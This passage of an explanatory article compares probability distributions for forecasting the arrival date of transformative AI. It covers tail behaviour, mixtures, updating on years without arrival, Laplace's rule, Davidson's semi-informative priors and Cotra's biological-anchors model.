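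Maresca also treats n as unknown within a fixed range. To simplify computation, the model stops at 60 years and moves the remaining probability to the case where AI never arrives, so "never" in this model means "not within 60 years". In the three-breakthrough example, a 3.4% chance of later arrival would be counted as "never".

Maresca chose the parameters to match published forecasts from Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, and from the forecasting site Metaculus. The Metaculus version gives more probability to the next few years and produces a one-year interest rate of 16% in the model, compared with 10% for Cotra's. He recommends the distribution partly because people can build their own version by estimating how many breakthroughs remain and how hard they are.

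### Crossing a threshold or finishing the last task

The inverse Gaussian is the distribution of the time capability takes to reach a threshold if it drifts upward at a steady rate with random shocks. Its density is √(λ/(2πt³)) × exp(−λ(t−μ)²/(2μ²t)). The mean wait, μ, is the distance to the threshold divided by the yearly drift, and λ is the distance squared divided by the yearly variance of the shocks.

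The forecaster's percentiles give μ = 19 years and λ = 6.5 years. With those values, a typical year's random shock is more than seven times as large as the drift, and capability falls in about 45% of years, which is nothing like the recent history of AI. A forecaster with percentiles of 2 and 8 years is presumably uncertain about the speed of progress or the height of the threshold, but the inverse Gaussian treats both as known.

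The Fréchet distribution, P(T > t) = 1 − exp(−(s/t)^α), describes the longest of many independent waits when each has a power-law tail. It would suit a milestone that needed many separate abilities, all developed at the same time, and arrived when the last one was ready. For the forecaster, α is 0.87 and s is 5.2 years. Because α is below 1, the mean wait is infinite.

### Six curves through the same two percentiles

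Each of these curves gives a 10% chance of arrival within 2 years and a 50% chance within 8.

| Distribution | Chance within 1 year | Chance within 5 years | 90th percentile (years) | Chance beyond 30 years | Chance beyond 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 4.0% | 31% | 19 | 1.5% | 1 in 2 billion |
| Gamma | 3.8% | 31% | 21 | 3.0% | 1 in 700,000 |
| Lognormal | 2.7% | 33% | 32 | 11% | 1.0% |
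| Log-logistic | 3.6% | 32% | 32 | 11% | 1.8% |
| Inverse Gaussian | 1.5% | 35% | 46 | 17% | 2.9% |
| Fréchet | 1.5% | 35% | 70 | 20% | 7.5% |

The choice of distribution hardly affects the chance of arrival within five years, but it moves the 90th percentile by half a century. A forecaster who can also state a 90th percentile can therefore narrow the choice considerably. A 90th percentile of about 20 years suggests the Weibull or the gamma, and one of 32 years suggests the lognormal or the log-logistic. The last two are symmetrical on a log scale, so they share all three percentiles and differ mainly at the extremes.

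Toby Ord's forecast is a useful test because its 10th percentile of 3 years and median of 12 are 1.5 times the 2 and 8 years used for the table, so the table applies once every time is multiplied by 1.5. The Fréchet then has a 90th percentile of 106 years, against his stated 100, and gives a 23% chance of arrival within five years, against his figure of about 1 in 5. It fits his forecast better than any two-parameter lognormal. His essay doesn't suggest that he was picturing the last of many parallel tasks, so the match supports the Fréchet as a summary of his numbers but not the process it assumes.

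The 100-year column doesn't always show which distribution has the heavier tail. The inverse Gaussian is formally light-tailed, but it gives more probability to waits of over 100 years than the log-logistic, which has a power-law tail. The log-logistic gives more probability only to waits of over about 190 years. For a forecast that covers this century, the probabilities at particular dates are more informative than whether the distribution is light-tailed or heavy-tailed.

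The LessWrong commenter who found the lognormal's tails too small at both ends suggested the Erlang, the Fréchet and the log-logistic as alternatives. Of these, only the log-logistic raises both tails in the table. The gamma, which includes the Erlang, makes early arrival more likely but late arrival much less likely, and the Fréchet does the opposite.

The commenter also guessed that a detailed causal model would gain only 1 to 2 bits of log score. Whether that is right depends on when AI arrives. If it arrives four years from now, the six curves in the table score within about 0.15 bits of each other. If it arrives in 60 years, the lognormal beats the Weibull by 7.7 bits, because it assigned that date about 200 times as much probability. The commenter's figure could be right on average and still badly understate how much score a thin-tailed distribution loses if AI arrives late.

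### Mixtures

Another answer in the thread is "a mixture of log-normals", which is a weighted average of several lognormal distributions. Its CDF is w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + …, where each weight is the forecaster's probability for that component and the weights add up to 1.

A mixture of lognormals can express doubt about σ. Suppose the forecaster keeps a median of 8 years but gives equal weight to a σ of 0.7 and a σ of 1.5. The 10th and 90th percentiles remain 2 and 32 years, but the chance of arrival within one year rises from the single lognormal's 2.7% to 4.2%, and the chance of a wait beyond 100 years from 1.0% to 2.3%. Doubt about σ is therefore a reason to use fatter tails than a single lognormal provides, and a reason to believe the commenter's complaint about both tails, which the thread doesn't explain.

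A mixture also suits a forecaster who sees several ways AI might arrive. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that scaling up present methods will be enough and a 50% chance that AI will need a new idea. If scaling is enough, the wait is lognormal with a median of 4 years and a σ of 0.5. If a new idea is needed, the median is 30 years and σ is 0.4.

The density then has two peaks. It reaches about 11 percentage points a year after three years, drops to 0.6 points after twelve, and rises to 1.8 points after about 26 years. The overall median is just over 12 years, which is lower than the 17-year average of the two medians. Because the overall median falls at the bottom of the dip, a forecaster who reported only that number would give one of the least likely dates between the peaks.

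The mixture's 80% interval runs from 2.6 to 42 years. A single lognormal with the same interval gives a 25% chance of arrival between years 8 and 16, but the mixture gives only 7%. A smooth curve with one peak cannot represent the view that transformative AI will probably come soon or else take decades.

A mixture of two stories doesn't always have two peaks. If the second story had a median of 15 years and a σ of 0.6, it would overlap the first enough to leave a single peak with a long shoulder. The mixture has two peaks only if the distributions are far apart relative to their widths and neither has a negligible weight.

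The drawback of a mixture is that the forecaster must choose many parameters. A mixture of two lognormals has five, and a few stated percentiles cannot determine them, so the forecaster should be able to defend each component separately. Adding components just to match the percentiles more closely would hide the guesswork.

### Evidence from projects and open problems

Measurements of how long large projects overrun and how long mathematical problems stay open offer some evidence on which family of distributions to use.

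In projects, the lognormal fits small pieces of work best. In *Emerge of scaling in project schedules*, Vazquez (2023) cites earlier data showing that delays to single activities are roughly lognormal. He also studied 118 construction schedules, each with at least 1,000 activities, and found that planned durations above ten days followed a power law instead. He attributes the power law to specialisation, which repeatedly splits old tasks into shorter ones.

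Vazquez derives a Fréchet distribution for the delay to a whole project, arguing that the longest delays dominate. His version has α equal to 1, so the expected delay is infinite. The derivation is doubtful, because the longest of many lognormal delays tends towards a light-tailed Gumbel distribution. His model also implies that many projects would have a 95% chance of finishing about ten or more years late. These delays are calculated from schedules rather than observed, and they are hard to believe of ordinary construction.

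The evidence on IT projects is more direct. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compared actual with estimated cost for 4,677 projects. The median project cost what its planners expected, but the mean ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.8, and one job budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000. Among projects that at least doubled their budgets, the chance of exceeding a given ratio x fell in proportion to 1/x^1.3. By that rule, one in twenty of these projects would cost at least twenty times its budget.

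A lognormal fitted significantly worse than this power law. The researchers' explanation is that a fault in one component can set off faults in others that depend on it, and they reproduced this in a simulation. They report that schedule overruns also followed a power law in the projects for which they had data. They cite an earlier study by Little that found that schedule overruns were lognormal, but it covered only 106 projects at one company.

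These results support a fatter late tail than the lognormal's for AI, but only weakly, because an overrun is measured as a ratio to a plan, and transformative AI has no agreed plan or scheduled completion date. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also left out cancelled projects, so their data can't be used to estimate the probability that transformative AI never arrives. The results apply most directly to a forecaster who starts from an engineering estimate, such as "eight years if the current approach works", and wants to know how wrong such estimates can be.

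Open problems in mathematics are closer to AI in one respect, since nobody knows in advance how to solve them. In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) collected 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 60 of them settled. The simplest adequate model was an exponential distribution with a hazard of 1% a year, or a half-life of 69 years. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal found a nearly exponential pattern in a Wikipedia list, but with a half-life of 117 years.

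Neither result shows that the exponential is the right family. Hisano and Sornette also fitted a lognormal, an inverse Gaussian and a Burr type III, which generalises the log-logistic, and found no significant difference in fit. Yet the chance that a conjecture stays open for more than 300 years is 0.3% under their inverse Gaussian, 5% under the exponential, 10.5% under the lognormal and 15.5% under the Burr.

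Long waits are also scarce in such a sample because most of the conjectures are young. The number of new conjectures grew by about 2% a year, which Hisano and Sornette show multiplies the density of observed waits by e^(−0.02t), a factor of only 0.018 at 200 years. A heavy tail could therefore be present but hardly visible. Bergal adds that people may remember old conjectures more readily if someone eventually solved them, and that the hardest may become the best known.

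Hisano and Sornette's model gave a 41% chance that the P versus NP problem, a central question about the limits of computation, would be settled by 2024. A constant hazard of 1% a year gives the same figure over the 53 years from 1971, when the problem was posed. But the problem was still open in 2012, and that hazard gives only 11% over the remaining 12 years. It remained unsolved at the end of 2024.

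A constant hazard described human mathematics reasonably well over short periods. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined mathematician Ben Green's list of 100 open problems and found that 13 were solved from 2019 to 2025, at a steady rate of just under two a year.

AI then raised the rate. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of the 4,000 major open problems it had given to one model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these results were full solutions. That is 6% of the 4,000 problems, which would have taken about six years to solve at 1% a year. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. These included the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic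 proved in November with the company's Claude models.

Every family fitted to the conjectures assumed that the pace of the past would continue or change smoothly. That assumption could also fail in a forecast of transformative AI, because AI already does a growing share of AI research. A forecaster who takes the possibility of a sudden acceleration seriously could use a mixture, with one component for that acceleration and another for progress at the present pace.

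## Revising the forecast as years pass without arrival

A forecast of when transformative AI will arrive goes out of date even if the only news is that it has not arrived yet, because some of the original probability now lies on past dates. The forecaster has to discard that part and scale up the rest so that it adds up to 100% again.

### Removing the dates that have passed

If s years have passed without arrival, the chance of waiting more than another t years is:

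P(T > s + t | T > s) = P(T > s + t) / P(T > s)

If AI has not arrived by a given date, a forecast can be revised by dropping the probability assigned to earlier dates and dividing each remaining probability by their total. This works on a table of probabilities as well as on a curve. Kokotajlo's older forecast for TED-AI gave a 28% chance of arrival before January 2029, 35% during the next presidential term and 37% later. If January 2029 comes without TED-AI, dividing the last two figures by 0.72 gives 49% and 51%. The median then moves from 2030 to just after January 2033.

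With a fitted curve, the new median is the point where the original CDF reaches (1 + F)/2, where F is the original probability of arrival in the years now past. For example, the lognormal starting in January 2027 has a median of 8 years and a σ of 1.08. After five years without arrival, F is 0.332, so the new median is where the CDF reaches 0.666. In a spreadsheet, LOGNORM.INV(0.666, 2.079, 1.082) returns 12.7 years from the start, which leaves a median wait of 7.7 years.

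| Years without arrival | Median date | Median remaining wait (years) | 80% interval for the remaining wait (years) | Chance of arrival in the next 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2035 | 8.0 | 2.0 to 32 | 33% |
| 2 | 2036 | 7.2 | 1.1 to 32 | 39% |
| 5 | 2039 | 7.7 | 1.1 to 36 | 37% |
| 10 | 2046 | 9.2 | 1.2 to 42 | 33% |
| 20 | 2059 | 12.1 | 1.7 to 54 | 26% |

The median date moves almost five years later in the first five years without arrival, as the original forecast implied it would. In January 2027 the forecaster gave a 50% chance of arrival by January 2035. After five years without arrival, that chance is 25%, but the original forecast also gave a 33% chance that AI would have arrived by then. Averaging over both outcomes gives 33% + 67% × 25%, which is the original 50%. Someone who says "about eight years away" in both 2027 and 2032 may therefore still be using the same forecast,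 updated only for the fact that AI has not arrived.

The revised curve is not lognormal, because its density starts high instead of at zero. A new lognormal fitted to the 10th and 90th percentiles in the five-year row would have a median of about 6 years instead of 7.7. Keeping the original curve and conditioning on non-arrival is safer than refitting, as is making a fresh forecast.

Each year without arrival raises never-mass, the probability that transformative AI never arrives, because it rules out some arrival dates but not the possibility of no arrival. If the forecaster starts with 10% never-mass and applies this lognormal to the other 90%, never-mass rises to 14% after five years, 21% after ten and 36% after twenty. After ten years, the median remaining wait is 14 years, compared with 9.2 years without never-mass.

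### How the hazard rate changes

The remaining wait can shrink or grow because the hazard rate, which is the density at time t divided by P(T > t), rises and then falls. For this lognormal, the rate is 6% per year at year one, peaks at 10% just after year four, and falls to 9% at year ten and 5% at year thirty. The early rise is consistent with a project that needs some time to succeed. After a long wait, a forecaster may conclude that the problem was probably harder than it looked, which fits the later decline.

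An exponential distribution has a constant hazard, so the median remaining wait stays the same as years pass. If it is eight years at the start, it is still eight years after a decade without arrival. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same model to AI agents, which may fail at any point during a task. A constant hazard implies that the longest tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes 50% of the time. For arrival dates, it implies a 20% chance of arrival within about a third of the median wait.

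The Pareto distribution's hazard rate is α/t, which falls over time. After s years without arrival, the median remaining wait is s × (2^(1/α) − 1), so it grows in proportion to the time already waited. When α is 1, the median remaining wait is s years.

The next table gives the median remaining wait, in years, for several of the distributions that fit a 10% chance of arrival within 2 years and a 50% chance within 8. The exponential matches only the 50% figure.

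| Distribution | At the start | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 8 | 5.9 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Exponential | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Log-logistic | 8 | 7.2 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| Lognormal | 8 | 7.7 | 9.2 | 12.1 |
| Fréchet | 8 | 10.5 | 16.5 | 28.9 |

The Fréchet and Weibull curves barely differ over the first five years, but after ten years without arrival, the Fréchet's median wait is more than three times the Weibull's. A forecaster who plans to keep using a curve should therefore ask what they would believe at that point and choose a distribution family that matches that belief.

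Biologists can sometimes use data to infer how a hazard changes over time. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) plots how many species survive to each age. A straight line means a constant hazard if one axis is logarithmic, and a power law if both are. The data for artiodactyls, the group that includes deer and pigs, fitted a constant hazard. Forecasters of transformative AI have only one wait to observe, so they have to judge how the hazard changes.

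### Forecasts from elapsed time alone

Some forecasting rules use almost no information except how long people have been trying. The usual starting point for AI research is a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by the end of 2026 the field had gone 70 years without producing AGI.

Pierre-Simon Laplace devised his rule of succession to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Applied to AGI, the rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes that before the first trial every value of that chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely. After N failures, the next trial has a 1/(N + 2) chance of success, and the chance that the next m trials all fail is (N + 1)/(N + m + 1). After 70 years without AGI, the rule gives a 1.4% chance of arrival in the next year, a 12% chance within ten years, and a median remaining wait of 71 years.

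Tom Davidson criticised this calculation in a March 2021 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Someone who applied the rule in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, falling to 83% with two-year trials and rising to 99% with one-month trials.

Laplace's rule gives different forecasts depending on how the waiting time is divided into trials. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates this with a region that has had no earthquakes for a decade. Counting the decade as one trial gives a 67% chance of another decade without an earthquake, but counting it as ten gives 52%. The paper solves this by letting the trials become arbitrarily short. If the event has not happened in a period T0, the chance that it does not happen in a further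 period t is then T0/(T0 + t). For AGI, this gives a 12.5% chance of arrival within ten years.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula by a different argument. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and assumed that his visit fell at a random point in its lifetime. There was then a 50% chance that he was in the middle half of that lifetime, which meant the Wall would stand for another one-third to three times its current age. He therefore predicted another 2⅔ to 24 years, and the Wall fell 20 years later. The same argument gives a 50% chance that AGI is between 23 and 210 years away. The median wait is 70 years, but the mean is infinite, as for a Pareto distribution with α = 1.

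A related observation, the Lindy effect, is that the expected future life of a technology or custom grows with its age. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) proves that if the expected remaining life is always a fixed multiple a of the current age, lifetimes follow a power law with exponent α = 1 + 1/a. If the two are equal, α is 2, and after 70 years without AGI the mean remaining wait is 70 years but the median is only 29. Under Gott's formula, the median is 70 years. People who say that something "will last about as long as it already has" rarely specify whether they are referring to the mean or the median.

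Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, raised the main objection to Gott. A random visit is equally likely to fall at any point in a lifetime of known length, but an observed age doesn't by itself determine the probabilities for an unknown length. The observer also needs a prior, meaning the probabilities they held before learning the age. They should then rule out lifetimes shorter than the present age and rescale the rest, as in the conditioning rule above. Gott's formula follows only if the prior density for the lifetime T is proportional to 1/T², which is a Pareto distribution with α equal to 1.

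Caves's counterexamples show that the formula gives very poor estimates when people know more than how long something has lasted. It gives a woman on her 50th birthday a one-in-three chance of living past 150. A captive who knows that a 30-minute timer has been running for 20 minutes has exactly ten minutes left, but the formula gives a two-thirds chance of at least ten.

A forecast based on elapsed time can also put an event too soon. Davidson's example is a month-old building, which nobody expects to stand for only one more month. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* accepts that the corrected formula is a poor guide when little time has passed and there was good reason to expect a long wait. The LessWrong post *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends choosing a lower probability for the first period, based on common sense or the record of comparable events.

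### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson's own method develops that recommendation. His milestone is software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no more than the human's cost. The forecaster chooses four inputs:

- the year when serious effort began
- what counts as a trial
- the chance of success on the first trial
- the number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate

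If the first trial has probability 1/γ of success and the prior includes v virtual successes, then after n failures the next trial has probability 1/(γ + n/v) of success. Laplace's rule is the case where γ = 2 and v = 1. Davidson's central estimate for γ is 300, and he favours a v between 0.5 and 1. With one trial per year from 1956 and v = 1, the 64 failures up to the end of 2020 lower the annual chance from 1/300 to 1/364. The chance that all of the next 16 trials also fail is 363/379, which leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

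The number of trials needed follows a beta-geometric distribution, which is Maresca's distribution with a single breakthrough. The chance that the first success comes on trial n is

P(N = n) = B(v + 1, b + n − 1) / B(v, b), where b = v(γ − 1)

and B is the beta function. When v is 1, the chance of needing more than n trials is simply b/(b + n). A first-trial probability of 1/300 therefore puts the median at 299 trials. The tail approaches a Pareto with α equal to v, so at Davidson's preferred values the mean number of trials is infinite.

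#### Choosing the inputs

The first-trial probability affects the answer most and has the weakest evidence behind it. Davidson estimated it by comparing AGI with several kinds of past achievement. Eleven ambitious technologies that scientific fields had set out to build, with a median completion time of 75 years, gave estimates between 1/300 and 1/50. The rarity of inventions that transform work and society suggested a ceiling of about 1/130. Mathematical conjectures gave 1/170, but he considered them the least relevant comparison. He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100 and said that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

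The starting year has a fairly small effect on the forecast, especially when the first-trial probability is low. Davidson also tried starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain's became affordable for a very large project. This raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8% with a first-trial probability of 1/300, and from 12% to 19% with 1/50. Someone who expected a long wait from the beginning learns little from a few decades of failure, so counting fewer of those decades barely changes their forecast.

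Defining a trial as a calendar year leaves out how much work is done in that year. Davidson's alternative definitions are a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI, or a 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest system. He estimated that the number of AI researchers was growing by about 11% a year, against 4.3% for American research as a whole, so each year contained more trials than in a typical field. Computing power was growing even faster. His table gives the chance of AGI by 2036 under each definition.

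| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, with effort starting around 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more training compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The central compute figure is high partly because it gives half its weight to a late start.

One objection is that AGI could not have arrived in 1957 because researchers had to solve many problems first. Davidson tested a version in which AGI requires several independent achievements, with the chance of success over the first century held fixed. Requiring two achievements raised the estimate from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raised it to 6.9%, because fixing the century's total shifts probability from the early decades to later ones. The model does not account for how many achievements remained in 2020.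 If three were still missing, each with a 20% chance by 2036 under Laplace's rule, the chance of completing all three would be 0.8%.

#### Combining the rules

Davidson combined his rules using a hyperprior, a set of probabilities for which rule is right. Each year without AGI shifts weight towards the rules that gave AGI a lower chance of arriving that year. For example, three rules might start with equal weight and have first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. Under these rules, the chances of no success in 64 years are 12%, 61% and 94%. Multiplying the equal weights by these chances and rescaling gives new weights of 7%, 36% and 56%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 5.4%, compared with 9.5% if the weights had stayed equal.

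His central forecast began with weights he chose by intuition: 30% on each of the three kinds of trial and 10% on AGI being impossible. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave between 1% and 18% by 2036, and between 5% and 35% by 2100.

These figures are based only on AGI not having arrived by the end of 2020. Davidson calculated that also assuming no AGI by 2025 would lower the 8% to 4.6%. Much of that fall is because 11 years remain until 2036 instead of 16. In the calendar-year version with a first-trial probability of 1/300, the annual chance falls only from 1/364 at the end of 2020 to 1/370 at the end of 2026.

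The method also leaves out everything AI researchers have achieved, comparisons between AI and human abilities, and expert opinion. In 2021 Davidson thought these omissions made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were so far from AGI. That reason for lowering them is much weaker now. A forecast based only on elapsed time, with any plausible starting year and first-trial probability, would put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 far below the 35% to 65% that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave in November 2026.

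In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, used Davidson's report for the more limited purpose of asking how strong the evidence must be before anyone should take a forecast of transformative AI this century seriously. He concluded that a few decades of failure to build it give little reason to doubt that it will arrive in the next few decades. After considering other evidence, he estimated a roughly 50% chance that by 2060 AI could automate essentially all the work of advancing science and technology, compared with 13% from Davidson's method.

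### Why evidence of progress usually outweighs elapsed time

An uneventful year is weak evidence when the forecaster expected one. The lognormal with a median of 8 years gives a 2.7% chance of arrival in the first year, so if that year passes without arrival, the probability of each later date rises by less than 3% of its previous value. A test result or a failed training method can change the forecast far more, because it can be several times as likely under one view of AI as under another.

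In the two-peaked mixture from the previous section, a test result can change the forecast much more than two years without arrival. The mixture gave equal weight to a scaling story with a median of 4 years and a new-idea story with a median of 30. Two years without arrival lower the probability of the scaling story only to 48%, and the overall median wait becomes about 13 years. Suppose that during those two years AI also passes a test that it was four times as likely to pass if scaling is enough as if a new idea is needed. The probability of the scaling story then rises to 79%, and the median wait falls to 3 years.

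Elapsed time matters more once a forecast has clearly run late. Under the scaling story, arrival within six years had a 79% chance, so six years without arrival would alone reduce the story's probability to 17%. A test result ten times as likely if the story is true as if it is false would then raise that probability to 68%. Like the captive with the timer, a forecaster who can see how much progress remains should rely on that more than on how long they have waited. But AI has no reliable timer, and measures of progress can mislead if the final steps are unusually hard.

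Forecasters should count each piece of evidence only once. A forecast made in 2029 from the latest benchmarks already assumes that transformative AI has not arrived, so discarding the probability before 2029 a second time would make the predicted arrival date too late.

### Why bad news can widen a forecast

People often expect their uncertainty to shrink as evidence accumulates, but a skewed forecast can become wider. Suppose that a year's research will either multiply the median of the 8-year lognormal by 1.5 or divide it by 1.5, with equal chances. Suppose also that either result would lower σ from 1.08 to 1.00. Ignoring the year that passes, the possible forecasts are:

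| News | Median (years) | 80% interval (years) | Width (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 8 | 2.0 to 32 | 30 |
| Good | 5.3 | 1.5 to 19 | 18 |
| Bad | 12 | 3.3 to 43 | 40 |

Bad news makes the interval ten years wider, even though the forecaster has become more certain in proportional terms. Averaged over the possible results, the width is 29 years, slightly less than before. New evidence cannot increase a finite variance on average, but a particular result can increase it.

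The AI Futures Project described the same pattern in its own model when it answered a comment on its December 2025 update. A reader had asked whether another year of data should reduce uncertainty about when AI would automate coding. The project replied that it should on average, but that uncertainty could easily rise if timelines came to look longer.

One reason was the long right tail, and the other was that computing power and the research workforce grow more slowly in the model's later years. An obstacle that requires a tenfold increase in computing power takes about two years to clear when computing power triples annually, but more than three when it only doubles. The same uncertainty about how much progress is needed therefore spans more years when arrival is further away.

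## Calculating an arrival date from uncertain inputs

Forecasters can calculate an arrival date instead of stating one directly. They treat transformative AI, or a milestone on the way to it, as the point where some measurable quantity reaches a required level. They then estimate how much further the quantity has to grow and how fast it is growing, and their uncertainty about both produces a distribution of dates.

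### Simulating the crossing date

Forecasters usually use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each input from the distribution the forecaster gave it, calculates when the quantity would cross the threshold, records the date and repeats the process. After 10,000 draws, sorting the dates gives every percentile. For example, the 1,000th date is the 10th percentile and the 5,000th is the median. With that many draws, random sampling error shifts a probability near 50% by only about half a percentage point, far less than uncertainty about the inputs does.

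To see what shape the distribution of waiting times might have, suppose AI capability has to double 6, 8 or 10 more times, and it doubles once, twice or three times a year. If the three values of each input are equally likely and the two inputs are independent, there are nine equally likely waits, shown here in years.

| Doublings needed | 1 doubling a year | 2 doublings a year | 3 doublings a year |
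|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

The waits are skewed even though both inputs are symmetrical. The shortest wait is 2 years below the median of 4 years, and the longest is 6 years above it. The skew comes from dividing by the rate. With the rate fixed at two doublings a year, the waits are symmetrical at 3, 4 and 5 years. With the distance fixed at 8 doublings, they are 2.7, 4 and 8 years.

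The same asymmetry appears in a real extrapolation. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes a calculation in which the revenue of leading AI companies starts at about $20 billion and grows 4.1-fold a year, reaching $100 trillion around the end of 2031. Doubling the annual growth factor to 8.2 would make that date two years earlier, while halving the factor to 2.05 would make it almost six years later.

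Growth rates near or below zero need special care. Suppose the threshold is 8 doublings away and a forecaster describes the growth rate as normal, with a mean of 2 doublings a year and a standard deviation of 1. Then 2.3% of the draws are negative, so the quantity shrinks and never reaches the threshold. If a program divides 8 by the rate without checking its sign, a rate of −0.5 gives −16 years, and the run is sorted among the earliest arrivals when it should count as never arriving. Another 1.3% of draws have a positive rate so low that 8 doublings take more than 40 years.

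#### Correlated inputs

The nine waits are equally likely only if the distance and the rate are unrelated. But if AI research is harder than expected, more progress may be necessary and each step may also take longer. In the extreme case, 10 doublings always go with the slowest rate and 6 with the fastest. The possible waits are then 2, 4 and 10 years, and the chances of a 2-year wait and a 10-year wait each rise from 1 in 9 to 1 in 3. If 10 doublings instead always go with the fastest rate and 6 with the slowest, the possible waits are 3.3, 4 and 6 years.

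Let N be the number of doublings needed and τ the doubling time, so the wait is N × τ. If ln N and ln τ are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the wait is exactly lognormal, with σ² = σ_N² + σ_τ² + 2ρσ_Nσ_τ. In the table below, N has a median of 8, τ has a median of six months, and each has a σ of 0.6.

| Correlation ρ | σ of the wait | 80% interval (years) | Chance beyond 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
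| −0.5 | 0.60 | 1.9 to 8.6 | 0.4% |
| 0 | 0.85 | 1.3 to 11.9 | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.04 | 1.1 to 15.2 | 6.1% |

The median is 4 years in every row, so a modeller who checks only the median won't notice a missing correlation. The correlation's sign also depends on how the modeller expresses the inputs. If distance correlates positively with doubling time, it correlates negatively with growth rate.

### Biological anchors

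Early models of this kind used the human brain to set the threshold. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the brain's processing speed with the trend in computers and predicted human-level AI by 2010, a date he later moved to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, instead estimated the computation needed to train a transformative model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations).

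Cotra was uncertain by many orders of magnitude about the FLOP required with 2020 methods, so she spread her probability over the logarithm of that number. Her distribution is a mixture, with a separate curve and weight for each comparison with biology.

| Anchor | What sets the training requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to adulthood, about 10^24 FLOP | 5% |
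| Short-horizon network | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within minutes | 20% |
| Medium-horizon network | The same, with feedback after up to about 12 days | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | The same, with feedback after up to about 32 years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems over evolutionary history, about 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
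| None of these | | 10% |

She then estimated when someone could afford each amount of computation. In her central case, the price of computation halved about every 2.5 years, and better algorithms halved the amount required every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run in that case reached $1 billion in 2025 and doubled every two years, up to about 1% of American GDP. The chance that transformative AI was affordable in a given year was the share of the mixture below the amount of computation someone could afford that year. She estimated a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of 2052, which the AI Futures Project rounds to 2050.

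Cotra treated growth as a known curve within each scenario, so the skew in her arrival dates came partly from that growth slowing. While all three trends continue, affordable effective computation doubles about 1.3 times a year, and a tenfold larger requirement adds about 2.6 years. Once spending reaches its ceiling, a tenfold increase adds about four years. The same proportional range of requirements therefore covers more years when the requirements are large. A lognormal that starts in 2020 and matches her 15% point and median has a σ of 0.67 and gives a 91% chance of arrival by 2100. Cotra's figure was just under 80%, in part because of the evolution anchor and the weight on "none of these".

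In August 2022 Cotra revised her forecast to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered her threshold for transformative AI because she thought AI that could automate AI research would soon lead to the other capabilities. She also now thought that training with short feedback might be enough. In her new forecast, the cumulative probability rises by almost 4 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040 but by only 1 point a year over the next decade, so the tail stayed long even though the median moved 12 years earlier.

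More recently, Cotra has had to revise an input. In January 2026 she forecast the length of software tasks that AI would be able to complete with a 50% success rate by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours and her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours, which are very close to the percentiles of a lognormal. By March, METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could handle tasks of about 12 hours, up from about 5 for the previous leading model. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her January forecasts of software ability "much too conservative".

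#### What growth rates do to the result

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, built a similar simulation without biological anchors. Its *Direct Approach Interactive Model* includes an input for how slowly trained human judges tell model-written text from human text. Epoch AI used an internal poll to give this input a lognormal distribution with a median of 53.1 and 15th and 85th percentiles of 9.84 and 290, which implies a σ of 1.63. Epoch AI also removed some of the probability on low compute requirements, since training runs of about 10^25 FLOP had not produced transformative AI. This applies the previous section's conditioning rule to compute instead of dates.

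*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* uses other forecasters' growth rates in Epoch's model. These rates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest between domain experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records).

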